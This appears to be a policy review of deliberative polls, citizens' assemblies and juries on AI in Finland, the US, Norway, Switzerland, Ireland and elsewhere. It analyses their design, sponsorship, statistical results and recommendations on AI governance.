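Whoever condenses a panel's recommendations can also change them. In April 2026, 470 students at the University of Turku in Finland met online in 86 small groups to advise on the use of AI in their studies. Each group wrote three recommendations. Kulha, Leino and colleagues (2026) reduced these 258 recommendations to six messages in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*, including that the university needs clear guidelines and should offer training.

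The summary is easy to read, but it doesn't show how many groups made each recommendation. It includes suggestions that an AI course could be compulsory and that the university should prefer European and Finnish suppliers where possible. Either idea might have come from one group or from fifty. Kulha and colleagues also gave the university all 258 recommendations in their original form, so the administration can check, but a legislator who receives only a summary can't.

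Members of an assembly usually vote on the wording themselves, but some organisers ask experts to comment on the draft first, as the Belgian ones did. This catches factual mistakes, but it also gives the experts a last chance to talk members out of a recommendation. Publishing the draft, the comments and the final text together would show whether the experts had corrected mistakes or changed what members recommended.

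### What "balance" means when experts disagree

Every organiser promises balanced evidence. On AI that promise is ambiguous, because specialists disagree widely about how dangerous the technology is.

Suppose a panel must decide whether companies need a licence before releasing their most powerful AI models. Suppose also that, in a survey of researchers, 60% put the chance of such models causing a catastrophe within 20 years at less than 1%, 30% put it between 1% and 10%, and 10% put it above 10%. The organisers have an hour for witnesses and could fill it in three ways.

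| Meaning of balance | What participants would hear | What might mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 30 minutes from someone who puts the risk below 1% and 30 from someone who puts it above 10% | The field looks evenly split, and the middle group disappears |
| Time in proportion to expert opinion | 36 minutes, 18 minutes and 6 minutes for the three groups | The most worried group has too little time to explain an unfamiliar argument |
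| Open presentation of the disagreement | The survey results, then witnesses from each group on why they differ and what would change their minds | Whoever describes the disagreement may describe it badly |

Giving each side equal time works well for arguments about what to do, which depend largely on values, but badly for factual estimates when far more experts are on one side. Dividing time in proportion to the number of experts on each side avoids this problem, but the proportions depend on whom a survey counts as an expert. A sample of engineers at AI companies might give quite different figures from a sample of academics who study accidents.

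A head count also doesn't settle whether to require a licence. Someone in this survey's reassuring majority could put the chance of catastrophe at 0.9% and still want a licence, because nearly one in a hundred is a high risk for a catastrophe. The panel needs to hear what would be lost by requiring a licence if the danger turns out to be small, and what could happen without one if it turns out to be large. Only the open presentation leaves much room for that.

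One drawback is that lay people's trust in science can break down when equally credible experts contradict each other and there is no clear way to choose between them, as *The politics of expertise in the covid-19 pandemic* (Leruth and Tortola, 2025) explains. Being candid about uncertainty can make this worse. The paper describes one possible remedy, the political scientist Roger Pielke's "honest broker", an expert who sets out the available choices without recommending any. Such a person could open the hour by explaining where the three groups disagree. Finding someone all three would accept may be difficult, because many AI specialists work for the companies concerned or for organisations that campaign against them.

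An hour on the licence would probably be fairest if it started with the survey and an account of what divides the researchers, then gave equal time to the cases for and against licensing.

### When AI companies co-organise the poll

Sponsors who can choose the subject rarely need to alter the evidence to steer the result. The 2025 forum on AI agents brought Stanford's researchers together with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies that build or use agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, lists better "product market fit" and more "trust and legitimacy with users" among the forum's benefits. Neither of the guiding questions Meta published covered whether companies should release agents at all or wait for new laws.

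Participants could still object to particular uses, and they were wary of letting agents handle risky medical or financial tasks. They had a say in how the product should behave, much as participants in Meta's 2023 poll could say whether chatbots should act as romantic partners.

The organisers have a reasonable reply to the charge of bias. Outside academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing on agents. The Stanford lab promised in advance to make the results public and then published its own report of them, so a company that disliked the answers could not easily have suppressed them. Companies can also say that they asked about decisions that are theirs to make, and that legislatures should decide whether to permit a technology.

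These protections make honest answers more likely, but they don't address questions the poll leaves out. Designers can use a finding that people support requiring agents to get a user's approval before spending money. That finding doesn't show that the public consents to agents, but a company that hopes to gain legitimacy from a poll has a motive to present it as consent. One way to test a sponsored poll is to check whether the questionnaire let participants support something against the sponsor's interests, such as delaying the product or keeping it out of some markets.

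Public funding doesn't remove the problem. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run both the EU and the Belgian panels, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds as the topic. A contractor that hopes for more work from a public body has some reason not to embarrass it.

### Does discussion push groups to extremes?

Even if nobody tries to influence a panel, the discussion itself might distort its views. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push members of a like-minded group further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. A panel of people who volunteered because AI worries them could end up far more alarmed than the evidence warrants, and a panel of enthusiasts could end up too optimistic.

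In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues describe two ways a group can shift its members' opinions. The first is informational. When most of the room favours a ban on facial recognition, most of the arguments raised will support a ban, so a person who arrived with one reason for it may leave with five. The second is social. People adjust their opinions towards what the group seems to approve of.

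The strongest evidence that well-run events avoid this comes from America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of its 47 proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of Republicans took one end of the scale, at least 15% of Democrats took the other, and most of the rest leaned the same way as their party. Participants discussed the proposals over a weekend in mixed, moderated groups of about 13. Republicans and Democrats moved substantially closer on policy and came to dislike each other less. Fishkin and colleagues say the results surprised them.

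This doesn't fully answer Sunstein, because his argument is about how a group moves as a whole, and two parties can converge on an extreme position. Fishkin and colleagues count a proposal as depolarised if both parties end up on the same side of the scale, even if the gap between them has grown.

*Deliberation and Polarization* reports a more direct test, in which 216 people in a laboratory divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Some deliberated in like-minded groups and others in mixed ones. Sunstein's theory predicts that a group of selfish people will become more selfish, but discussion consistently moved decisions towards a fair division. However, sharing money has an obvious fair answer that people may feel embarrassed to reject aloud, and most questions about AI have no such answer.

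Mixed groups and a balanced briefing counter the informational mechanism quite well, because members hear the other side's arguments. Social pressure is harder to remove, especially in an assembly, where members must agree on a text with people they have come to know over several weekends.

### AI tools in the discussion

Organisers have begun to use AI to answer participants' questions, summarise discussions and draft recommendations, which gives the software some of the influence of a witness, a facilitator and an editor. Xia and colleagues compared two chatbots in discussions of Dutch climate policy. One looked for common ground and seemed to move people further towards the view their group already held. The other introduced missing perspectives and reduced that tendency. The study included only 16 students in four groups, so it supports little more than caution about consensus-seeking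 software.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without suggesting any. Their groups then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of discussion quality than groups that hadn't reflected beforehand, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. The gain was largest where members disagreed. The index doesn't measure whether the chatbot influenced what people concluded.

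The Turku students were taking part in an experiment that could show this. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a design that randomly varies whether a group uses AI while learning about the topic and whether it uses AI to combine its members' viewpoints. Comparing the four resulting kinds of group should show how each use separately affects knowledge, attitudes and trust. According to the University of Turku, AI agents supported only some of the discussions, leaving the others for comparison.

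Kulha and colleagues' final report gives the students' recommendations but leaves the effects of the language model for later publication. The results on attitudes will be most relevant to concerns about steering, because the students used AI to help decide how much a university should use AI. If groups that learned from the software end up more favourable to it than groups that learned only from people, organisers will have to treat it as a potentially biased source.

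## What have deliberative polls on AI found?

Deliberative polls on AI have covered chatbots, software agents, camera glasses and the algorithms that governments and employers use to make decisions. In most of the polls with published figures, participants ended with a better opinion of AI in general and firmer objections to AI that acts without people's knowledge. Researchers from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab took part in all six polls below. Meta co-organised four of them, which is why many of the questions are ones a technology company needs answered.

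| Poll | Participants | Control group | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI act, October 2025 | 202 across the US, 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 | Rules for algorithms that make decisions about people |
| AI agents, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | No size in the public summaries | How people should use agents and where they are most valuable |
| AI glasses, November 2025 | 319 in the US, 261 in India | No size in the reports | What happens to privacy and who should set the rules |
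| AI agents, October 2024 | Nearly 900 in five countries | 1,033 | How agents should personalise their help and interact with users |
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | 1,108 | What principles should guide chatbots' dealings with users |
| Norwegian public services, June and September 2022 | 118 | 89 | Whether public bodies should use AI in three kinds of decision |

The list is incomplete. For example, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a Taiwanese poll on using AI to make online information more trustworthy.

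### The polls of late 2025

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab polled a national sample and a separate group of Coloradans on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which the state later replaced before it took effect. The topics included consumers' rights and AI in the workplace, but not systems that generate text or images. Of the six polls, this one had the questions closest to those a legislature has to decide.

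Two samples allow a comparison between Colorado and the rest of the country, but the Colorado group has only 52 people, so its percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points. The two groups would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The lab's overview describes this design but leaves the results to a separate report.

A month later, 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents in the forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. They favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk work. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were also open to riskier uses, such as medical and financial tasks, if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. According to Meta, participants in both countries wanted agents to adapt to local culture by asking users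 about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

Neither summary gives percentages, so the preference for compulsory approval could reflect a majority of, say, 55% or 85%, which a company or regulator might treat very differently. The lab planned another round for 2026, with more companies.

The newest detailed figures concern AI glasses, which combine a camera with an AI assistant. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) lists the guiding questions: how expectations of privacy will change as such devices spread and who should decide the rules. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published separate reports on the American (2026) and Indian (2026) participants.

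| Proposal | US support, before → after | Indian support, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 52.5% → 39.4% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 70.1% → 76.1% |
| The wearer controls when the glasses process and record | 72.5% → 85.5% | 81.0% → 81.2% |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 64.9% → 74.1% |
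| Schools and workplaces decide on their own premises | 62.7% → 80.4% | 75.0% → 79.6% |
| There are no rules for use in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 42.2% → 37.0% |

(The Indian report's text gives 29.4% for support for constant recording after deliberation, but the categories in its table add up to 100% only with 39.4%.)

Changes in support alone can understate or overstate how much opinion shifted. American support for constant recording barely moved, but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7% as people who had been undecided or neutral turned against it. American support for government rules in public places rose by 7 points, while the share with no opinion fell by about the same amount. The average rating hardly changed, so there is little sign that supporters of government rules won over their opponents.

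After deliberation, 74.1% of Indian participants wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses in public, and 71.4% wanted people to decide for themselves, so at least 45% must have supported both. Half also supported letting the AI assistant decide. Some participants may have wanted the law to set limits and individuals to choose within them. Others may have tended to agree with any proposal they were shown. Because participants rated each proposal separately, the poll doesn't show who they would want to decide if they could pick only one.

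The Indian sample does not appear representative of the general population, although the lab describes it that way. Men made up 62% of participants and graduates 45%, and only 18% lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. The sample is probably closer to Indians who already use AI tools than to the country as a whole.

The questionnaire also asked participants to imagine that many people wear AI glasses ten years from now. The order of preference for what the glasses should record stayed the same in both countries. Some participants expected the technology to handle recording better by then, but they still wanted to control it.

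Both reports mention a control group but compare its answers with the participants' only before the event. The changes in the table may therefore include some that would have happened anyway. Opinions on a product that few people own seem unlikely to shift much within weeks, but the 2023 poll on chatbots shows that a control group's answers can change too.

### Norway, before ChatGPT

The earliest of the six polls produced a clear result, supported by a control group. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked Norwegians about using AI in three decisions: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and who should get parole. The poll was held as two events in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

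The article's supplement gives average support on a scale from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support), with 4 as neutral.

| Use of AI | Participants, before → after | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 → 5.2 | +0.95 | +0.07 | +0.88 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.3 → 5.2 | +0.86 | +0.06 | +0.80 |
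| Deciding on parole | 3.6 → 4.5 | +0.90 | −0.07 | +0.97 |

These effects are large, each more than half a standard deviation, or roughly twice the biggest change of opinion in the Tanzanian experiment on natural gas. The average participant went from leaning against AI in parole decisions to leaning in favour. Parole still ended with the least support of the three, as one might expect of a decision about someone's liberty.

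The makeup of the sample is a bigger concern than the size of the control group. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population, but only 207 (less than 1%) became participants or controls. Of those 207, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%. Weighting the answers by age, sex and county barely changed the results, but people willing to spend a day discussing algorithms may still be easier to persuade that algorithms are useful.

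Arnesen and colleagues conclude that participants became more supportive after learning more about the three uses. However, participants rated their own knowledge, so the ratings show only that they felt better informed. On AI, the average rating rose by about 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale, from closer to "not much" to closer to "quite a lot". The control group's average rating stayed almost the same.

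### Chatbots in four countries

Meta's 2023 poll is the largest, and the report by Chang and colleagues gives the participants' and control groups' answers item by item. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as controls.

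About 39% of those invited completed the event, compared with 74% of the controls. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a second questionnaire, so the two groups may have differed by the end even if the original split was fair. In Germany, participants and controls already gave significantly different ratings on 13 of 36 items before deliberation, compared with one to three items in the other countries.

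Most participants wanted a chatbot to tell users that it is a machine when they sign up or in occasional reminders. Only 3% to 5% thought it unnecessary to tell users at all. The share who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain.

After deliberation, about 37% of participants in each country supported letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, and 43% to 51% opposed it. At least 73% in each country supported a rival proposal to train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship.

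More people supported a broader proposal, that users should be able to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law, whether or not they are informed. Support ranged from 42% in the United States to 64% in Brazil, where the proposal that mentioned romance got 26 points less. This result is harder to explain. Romance with a chatbot is legal, so anyone who accepts the broader proposal should also accept romance for informed users. Participants may have read "interact" more narrowly than "use", or they may have liked a general freedom until they saw an example of it. In either case, their answers still depended on the wording after a weekend of discussion.

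### Which changes came from deliberating?

Chang and colleagues subtract each control group's change from the participants' change on all 36 items. Take the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations to improve the service even if the user doesn't know. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average American participant's rating fell by 0.97. The average American control's rating also fell, by 0.37. The difference-in-differences is therefore

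−0.97 − (−0.37) = −0.60.

People who had not deliberated also showed a drop, more than a third as large as the one among participants. They may have seen something in the news, or the first questionnaire may have made them think about their privacy.

Repeating the calculation for 36 items in four countries gives 144 results. A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If deliberation had no effect, about seven of the 144 would still be significant at this level. The actual number is 30: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Ten of these are also significant at the stricter 1% level, where chance alone would produce one or two.

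Deliberation certainly changed some opinions, but perhaps a quarter of the significant results are due to chance, and there is no way to tell which. One significant result in one country is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when opinions shift in the same direction in the four countries, because each had its own sample and control group.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
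|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | −1.15† | −0.46 | −0.49† | −0.60† |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can see and delete them | +0.57† | +0.33 | +0.99† | +0.51† |
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible even if the user doesn't know | −0.52† | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01† | +0.13 | +0.39 |
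| Use international organisations' perspectives even where local ones conflict | −0.55† | −0.09 | +0.49† | −0.25 |
| Let users get AI help in their relationships without telling the other person | −0.73† | +0.45† | +0.27 | −0.27 |

(† marks results that are significant at the 5% level.)

The first two rows show the poll's firmest finding. Support for using past conversations without the user's knowledge fell in all four countries, and in three of them it fell significantly more than in the control group. Support for using the same conversations with the user's knowledge, and with a way to delete them, rose in all four countries and significantly so in the same three. The chatbot would do much the same thing with the data in both cases, but people's views shifted in opposite directions depending on whether the user knew and had control.

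The changes behind the two figures in the last row do not support the cultural divide they seem to show. Both figures are significant, and on their own they suggest that deliberation turned Brazilians against secret AI help in relationships, such as letting a chatbot write one's messages to a partner, and made Germans more tolerant of it.

| Secret AI help in relationships (0 to 10) | Before | After | Change |
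|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian participants | 4.44 | 3.99 | −0.45 |
| Brazilian controls | 4.84 | 5.12 | +0.28 |
| German participants | 3.16 | 3.04 | −0.12 |
| German controls | 3.88 | 3.31 | −0.57 |

Support for this kind of secrecy fell slightly among German participants. The result was positive only because support fell much more in the control group, which had started out more favourable. By the end, the two groups were close together. After the event, 64% of participants opposed the secrecy, so it would be wrong to tell a German legislator that people accept it once they have thought about it.

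A control group reliably shows what participants would have thought without deliberating only if both groups start with the same opinions, and in Germany they often didn't. About half of the largest German figure, on relying on national organisations' sources, also comes from a fall in the control group. It is therefore sensible to look at the change in each group before interpreting the difference between them.

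The Brazilians and Spaniards also moved in opposite directions on international organisations, and here most of the movement came from the participants themselves. Support fell from 70% to 62% in Brazil and rose from 47% to 55% in Spain. Despite the opposite signs in the table, the two countries moved closer to agreement, with the gap between them shrinking from 23 points to 7.

### Agents in five more countries

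By October 2024, companies were developing agents that could remember a user's habits and act without waiting for instructions. Meta and Stanford held a Community Forum on these agents with participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats the event as five independent deliberations because the organisers recruited each country's sample separately.

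Participants considered 19 proposals. They preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers about them, rather than accept a default or decide only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything and to be open about the tasks they complete. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants found AI help with human relationships more acceptable if the other person knew about it. Participants in the four countries polled in 2023 had reached the same view.

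Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports on a survey of 1,068 Indians, of whom 570 joined the participant or control group. After deliberating, 271 completed the final questionnaire. Support rose most, by 17.9%, for letting users select and update what an agent remembers. It also rose for agents that nudge users without being asked, but fell for agents that act on their own where the proposal didn't ensure transparency.

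### Does learning make people more favourable to AI?

The Norwegian results suggest that people support AI more once they know more about it. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban start from the premise that deliberative polls can raise optimism about AI, and ask whether the effect varies with age, sex, education and income. If learning about AI does raise support, a government that wants to use it might conclude that it only needs to explain itself better.

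Meta's polls offer some support for this. The share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact on people's everyday life, work and personal life rose in every country in all three years with published figures. In 2024 it rose by 8 to 12 points in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, but by only 1 point in South Africa. For the other two years, the reports also give scores on five factual questions about AI.

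| Country and year | Average gain in correct answers | Think AI has a positive impact, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | 3.7 points | 77.6% → 81.7% |
| Germany, 2023 | 11.4 points | 56.4% → 61.0% |
| Spain, 2023 | 9.5 points | 65.8% → 74.6% |
| United States, 2023 | 9.5 points | 49.8% → 54.4% |
| India, 2025 | 5.6 points | 77.7% → 82.3% |
| United States, 2025 | 13.4 points | 38.2% → 47.2% |

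The link between learning and optimism is weak. German participants learned three times as much as Brazilian participants, but opinions of AI improved by almost the same amount in both groups. Six cases are too few to show how closely the two are related, and the quiz changed between the two years. A better test would compare participants within each country to see whether those who learned most also became most positive about AI.

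Participants also learned AI terms more easily than how AI works. In 2025, the share of American participants who could pick out the right description of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew that a "hallucination" is a false answer from a model rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, about the same as before. In India, after an event devoted to AI wearables, 33% could identify the right description of them, slightly fewer than before. A much better understanding of how the technology works therefore probably doesn't explain why participants became more positive.

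Familiarity with AI is an alternative explanation. More participants had used a chatbot by the end of the 2023 poll, and in Turkey the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% during the 2024 forum. Someone who has just found a chatbot helpful has a reason to think better of AI that has little to do with the briefing. Participants' experience of the polling may also have left a good impression, since they met on an AI-assisted platform and a technology company co-organised the event. In the 2025 poll on glasses, 20% of Americans and 51% of Indians agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The Indian figure is too high to ignore, though some of it may reflect the same readiness to agree that appears elsewhere in their answers.

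The reports also do not compare the rise in positive views with the change in the control groups. In the United States, outside events seem to have changed views more than deliberation did. The share of Americans who held a positive view before deliberating fell by about 12 points between 2023 and 2025. A weekend of deliberation in 2025 raised it by 9 points, which left it no higher than it had been before deliberation in 2023.

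People can view AI positively and still want strict rules for it. In the 2025 poll on glasses, Americans became more positive about AI's effect on their lives, while support for no rules in public places fell by more than 11 points. In the 2023 poll, agreement that AI saves companies time and money rose in every country, as did agreement that chatbots raise privacy concerns. People who had already used chatbots began that poll more permissive than people who hadn't, and the two groups generally moved towards each other. The experienced users' shift towards caution suggests that learning about AI doesn't simply make people more favourable to it.

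The Norwegian poll is the best evidence that people can become more favourable to AI without being offered safeguards. Its three questions attached no conditions to the use of AI, and support rose on all of them. But participants were judging specific uses by public authorities after hearing experts explain them, and they may have assumed there would be some human oversight. In the chatbot poll, the proposals specified whether the user would know, and this often determined whether support rose or fell.

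Together, the polls suggest that people become more willing to accept AI when they understand what it is for and expect to keep some control over it. They don't show that better-informed citizens will accept whatever a company or ministry proposes. Opposition to a secret scoring system, for example, might well grow if the government explained it more fully.

### What the polls did not ask

Most of the proposals concern how a product should behave once it is on sale. None of the 36 items in the 2023 comparison let participants say that a company should delay a chatbot or keep it off the market. The poll on glasses did ask who should make the rules, but not what the rules should be or what should happen to a company that broke them. Colorado's act raised those legal questions, so detailed results from that poll would be especially useful to legislators.

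The proposals also seldom attached a drawback to a safeguard. Between 78% and 88% of participants in 2023 favoured letting users see and delete their chat history, but they didn't have to give up anything in return. Support might be lower if the feature made a free service cost €5 a month, or if deleting the history made the chatbot noticeably worse. The question about reminders did include a drawback, because reminders can be annoying, and participants chose less transparency than they could have had. A regulator who wants to know how much people would give up for privacy needs more questions with trade-offs like this.

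People other than the user get less attention. The glasses poll covered bystanders, and the chatbot and agent polls asked about partners who don't know that AI is involved. But most proposals concern what a customer would want from a product. Questions about user settings can't capture the interests of someone whose job an agent takes over, or who lives next to the data centre that runs it.

The published questions also leave out the most serious risks. None of them covers whether governments should license the most powerful models, how small the chance of a catastrophe must be before a company may release such a model, or who should be able to order a shutdown. The proposals that participants rated in 2025 were about glasses, although the quiz they took beforehand tested whether they could define frontier AI.

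## What have citizens' assemblies and juries on AI recommended?

Members of an assembly or jury can write their own proposals, unlike participants in a deliberative poll. A county assembly in Washington State, an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland and an Irish jury on health care have recently written extensive proposals on AI. All three accepted that AI has a place in public life, provided that people stay in control of it and a new public body oversees it. They differed more on jobs. Many of their recommendations would need a lot of work before a legislature could enact them.

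### Snohomish County, 2026

The Snohomish assembly was asked how the county should use AI to make its services more effective and efficient, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. The question assumed that the county would make some use of AI. One member told KNKX that she had arrived hoping to stop everything and came to understand that this was "completely not an option".

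Civic Genius, the league's programme for such events, ran the assembly with money from five foundations. It posted 15,000 invitations to random addresses and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations, to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 for about 40 hours' work over three weekends in May and June, and the organisers provided childcare.

The witnesses included technology specialists from the University of Washington, a law professor, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and a former prime minister of Norway. No county staff spoke because the county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, although a county councillor had suggested sending people from the IT department. As a result, members who argued over whether an AI system should be allowed a 5% or a 15% error rate had no county witness to ask how often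 staff get the same cases wrong, or what checks the county already makes.

On the second weekend, members acted out imaginary scenes. In one vivid scene, a caller reporting a heart attack got an AI phone operator that didn't recognize the emergency. The county doesn't have such a system. People answer its 911 calls, and a program called Cora helps them decide what to ask. A scene in which Cora caught something a tired operator had missed might have left a different impression.

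Assembly members voted anonymously on their phones and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, each of which needed 80% support to pass. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) lists several of the approved proposals: humans should always make the final decision, staff should disclose when they use AI to answer an email, the county should publish a plan for keeping data safe, and residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks. Another would create a "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees to classify each AI system by risk and plan the audits. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written with the help of AI, also lists pilot projects and staff training.

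### French-speaking Switzerland, 2025

The Swiss assembly had a much broader subject, since its members chose the issues themselves. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. They received completed questionnaires from 734 people, 177 of whom were free and willing to attend. A weighted lottery picked 40 of the 177, using targets for age, sex, education and political position.

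The members met for four days in November 2025. They first heard from a professor at the EPFL AI Center, two members of the national parliament and a speaker from CH++, an organisation that promotes technical expertise in politics. They voted on which issues mattered most, cut eight groups of issues to five, and split into five working groups to write objectives and proposals. On the last day the whole assembly debated and edited the drafts. It could keep at most two per issue for society at large and two for policymakers, and it voted on which to keep when there were more.

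That makes 20 proposals. (The English version of the report numbers only 19, with one missing from the fifth issue.) The main ones for policymakers are:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies, and long-term funding for AI research;
- expert centres for training and prevention, and more money for sport, culture and other activities that bring people together;
- a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and unemployment insurance that helps people change careers;
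- official recognition for a label that certifies human-made work, and stronger copyright;
- an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a task force against cybercrime.

Public money for clubs and theatres is the most unusual idea on the list, and a pollster probably would not have suggested it. Members worried about what they called an "all-AI" world, in which software replaces human company, and they wanted the state to fund ways for people to spend time together, which rules about chatbot behaviour would not provide.

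The independence of the research proposal is more doubtful. It names EPFL first among the institutions that might receive the money, and EPFL's AI centre organised the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied the main scientific witness. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which shows only that they noticed no bias. The proposal may be sensible, and the assembly might well have made it without EPFL's involvement, since Swiss people trust universities. A parliamentary committee would still be wise to check whether a panel convened by someone else supports it.

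### The Swiss proposals and the survey

The questionnaire sent with the invitations also surveyed the opinions of a group larger than the assembly. What the assembly later wrote matches those opinions poorly in places.

| Subject | Survey of 734 people | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people when they are dealing with a machine | 90% in favour | A label for human-made work, but no duty to disclose AI |
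| Personal data | The most popular policy priority, chosen by 68% | Courses on data protection; audits of good practice |
| Jobs | 59% very or extremely concerned about losses; about 17% chose them as a priority | A levy, retraining and changes to unemployment insurance |
| Uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 63% very or extremely concerned; about 40% chose it as a priority | No separate proposal; the preamble calls for limits on AI's autonomy |
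| Who should govern AI | 31% named the Swiss government; 27% didn't know | A new federal office |

(The report gives most of the priorities as shares of all answers, and respondents could choose two. The figures of 17% and 40% convert them into approximate shares of people.)

The missing duty to disclose AI is the most surprising difference. The report's preamble stresses human ties and warns against treating AI as human, so the omission doesn't show that deliberation turned members against the duty. Members could make only two proposals per issue and audience, and may have left it out because nobody disputed it. Or the group working on the origin of texts and images may have thought that fake content would soon be everywhere and that certifying the human part was more practical.

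The results on jobs show how much the form of a question matters. Most respondents were worried about job losses, but few picked them when they could choose only two issues and privacy was one of the options. The assembly could choose five, so jobs competed less directly with data protection. Neither result is a better measure of what the Swiss want, because the survey shows people's top priorities and the assembly shows what they think is worth doing when they can do several things.

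Only about one in ten people who got the letter answered the survey. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little, so respondents were probably more at ease with AI than those who didn't reply. Only 13% of respondents said they had used no AI tool in the past year.

### The Irish jury on AI in health care, 2024

IPPOSI, an Irish platform that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, asked a jury whether Ireland should increase its use of AI in health care. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that 371 people submitted detailed applications. An independent lottery selected 24 of them to match the census on gender, age, location, ethnicity and education. An oversight panel of specialists in health care, ethics, digital policy and patient advocacy supervised the process.

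Jurors heard expert witnesses in six online sessions between September and December 2024, and spent a weekend together in November. They finished 19 recommendations that weekend and six more by online vote in December. Jurors rated each one "love it", "like it", "live with it", "lament it" or "loathe it". A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three.

The jury said that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them". It asked for a national strategy by 2026, fair access, secure data, training for staff and computer systems that can exchange records. The Independent also reported that jurors wanted more money to help the technology spread.

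Its most detailed recommendation was for a statutory regulator. According to the Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, jurors wanted it to set and enforce standards (including for licensing and data), penalise breaches and publish reports on compliance. A separate commissioner would handle complaints and explain to the public how hospitals use AI. Hospitals would also need plans for when a system fails.

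### Other panels

In November 2026, the newest panel to discuss AI, made up of about 150 people from all 27 EU countries, finished 23 recommendations on democratic life, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The panel also covered social media, political transparency, inequality and crisis preparedness, so it had much less time for AI than the Snohomish assembly did. *The Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Rempel, Leeming and colleagues, 2025) is the final report of an assembly held in England.

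Earlier panels made similar recommendations. In 2023 a British campaign group, Connected by Data, brought 11 people to events around the UK government's summit on AI safety. The participants called for international governance, a say for citizens and training for workers. In 2024 the Belgian panel of 60 was more specific about existing law, asking the EU to give deepfakes a higher risk level.

An Australian jury of 30 also met in 2023 to decide under which circumstances, if any, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* reports that the jurors closely matched the population on education, age and ancestry. The words "if any" in the charge are worth copying because they let jurors answer "none", an option the Snohomish charge did not allow.

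### What recurs and what doesn't

The same few demands appear in Washington, Switzerland and Ireland, but the bodies often meant different things by them.

| Theme | Snohomish County | French-speaking Switzerland | Ireland (health care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Humans make final decisions; staff check results that harm a resident | Limits on AI's autonomy, in the preamble only | AI works alongside people and never replaces them |
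| Transparency | Notice when residents deal with AI; disclosure in emails | A label for human-made work | Public reports on compliance |
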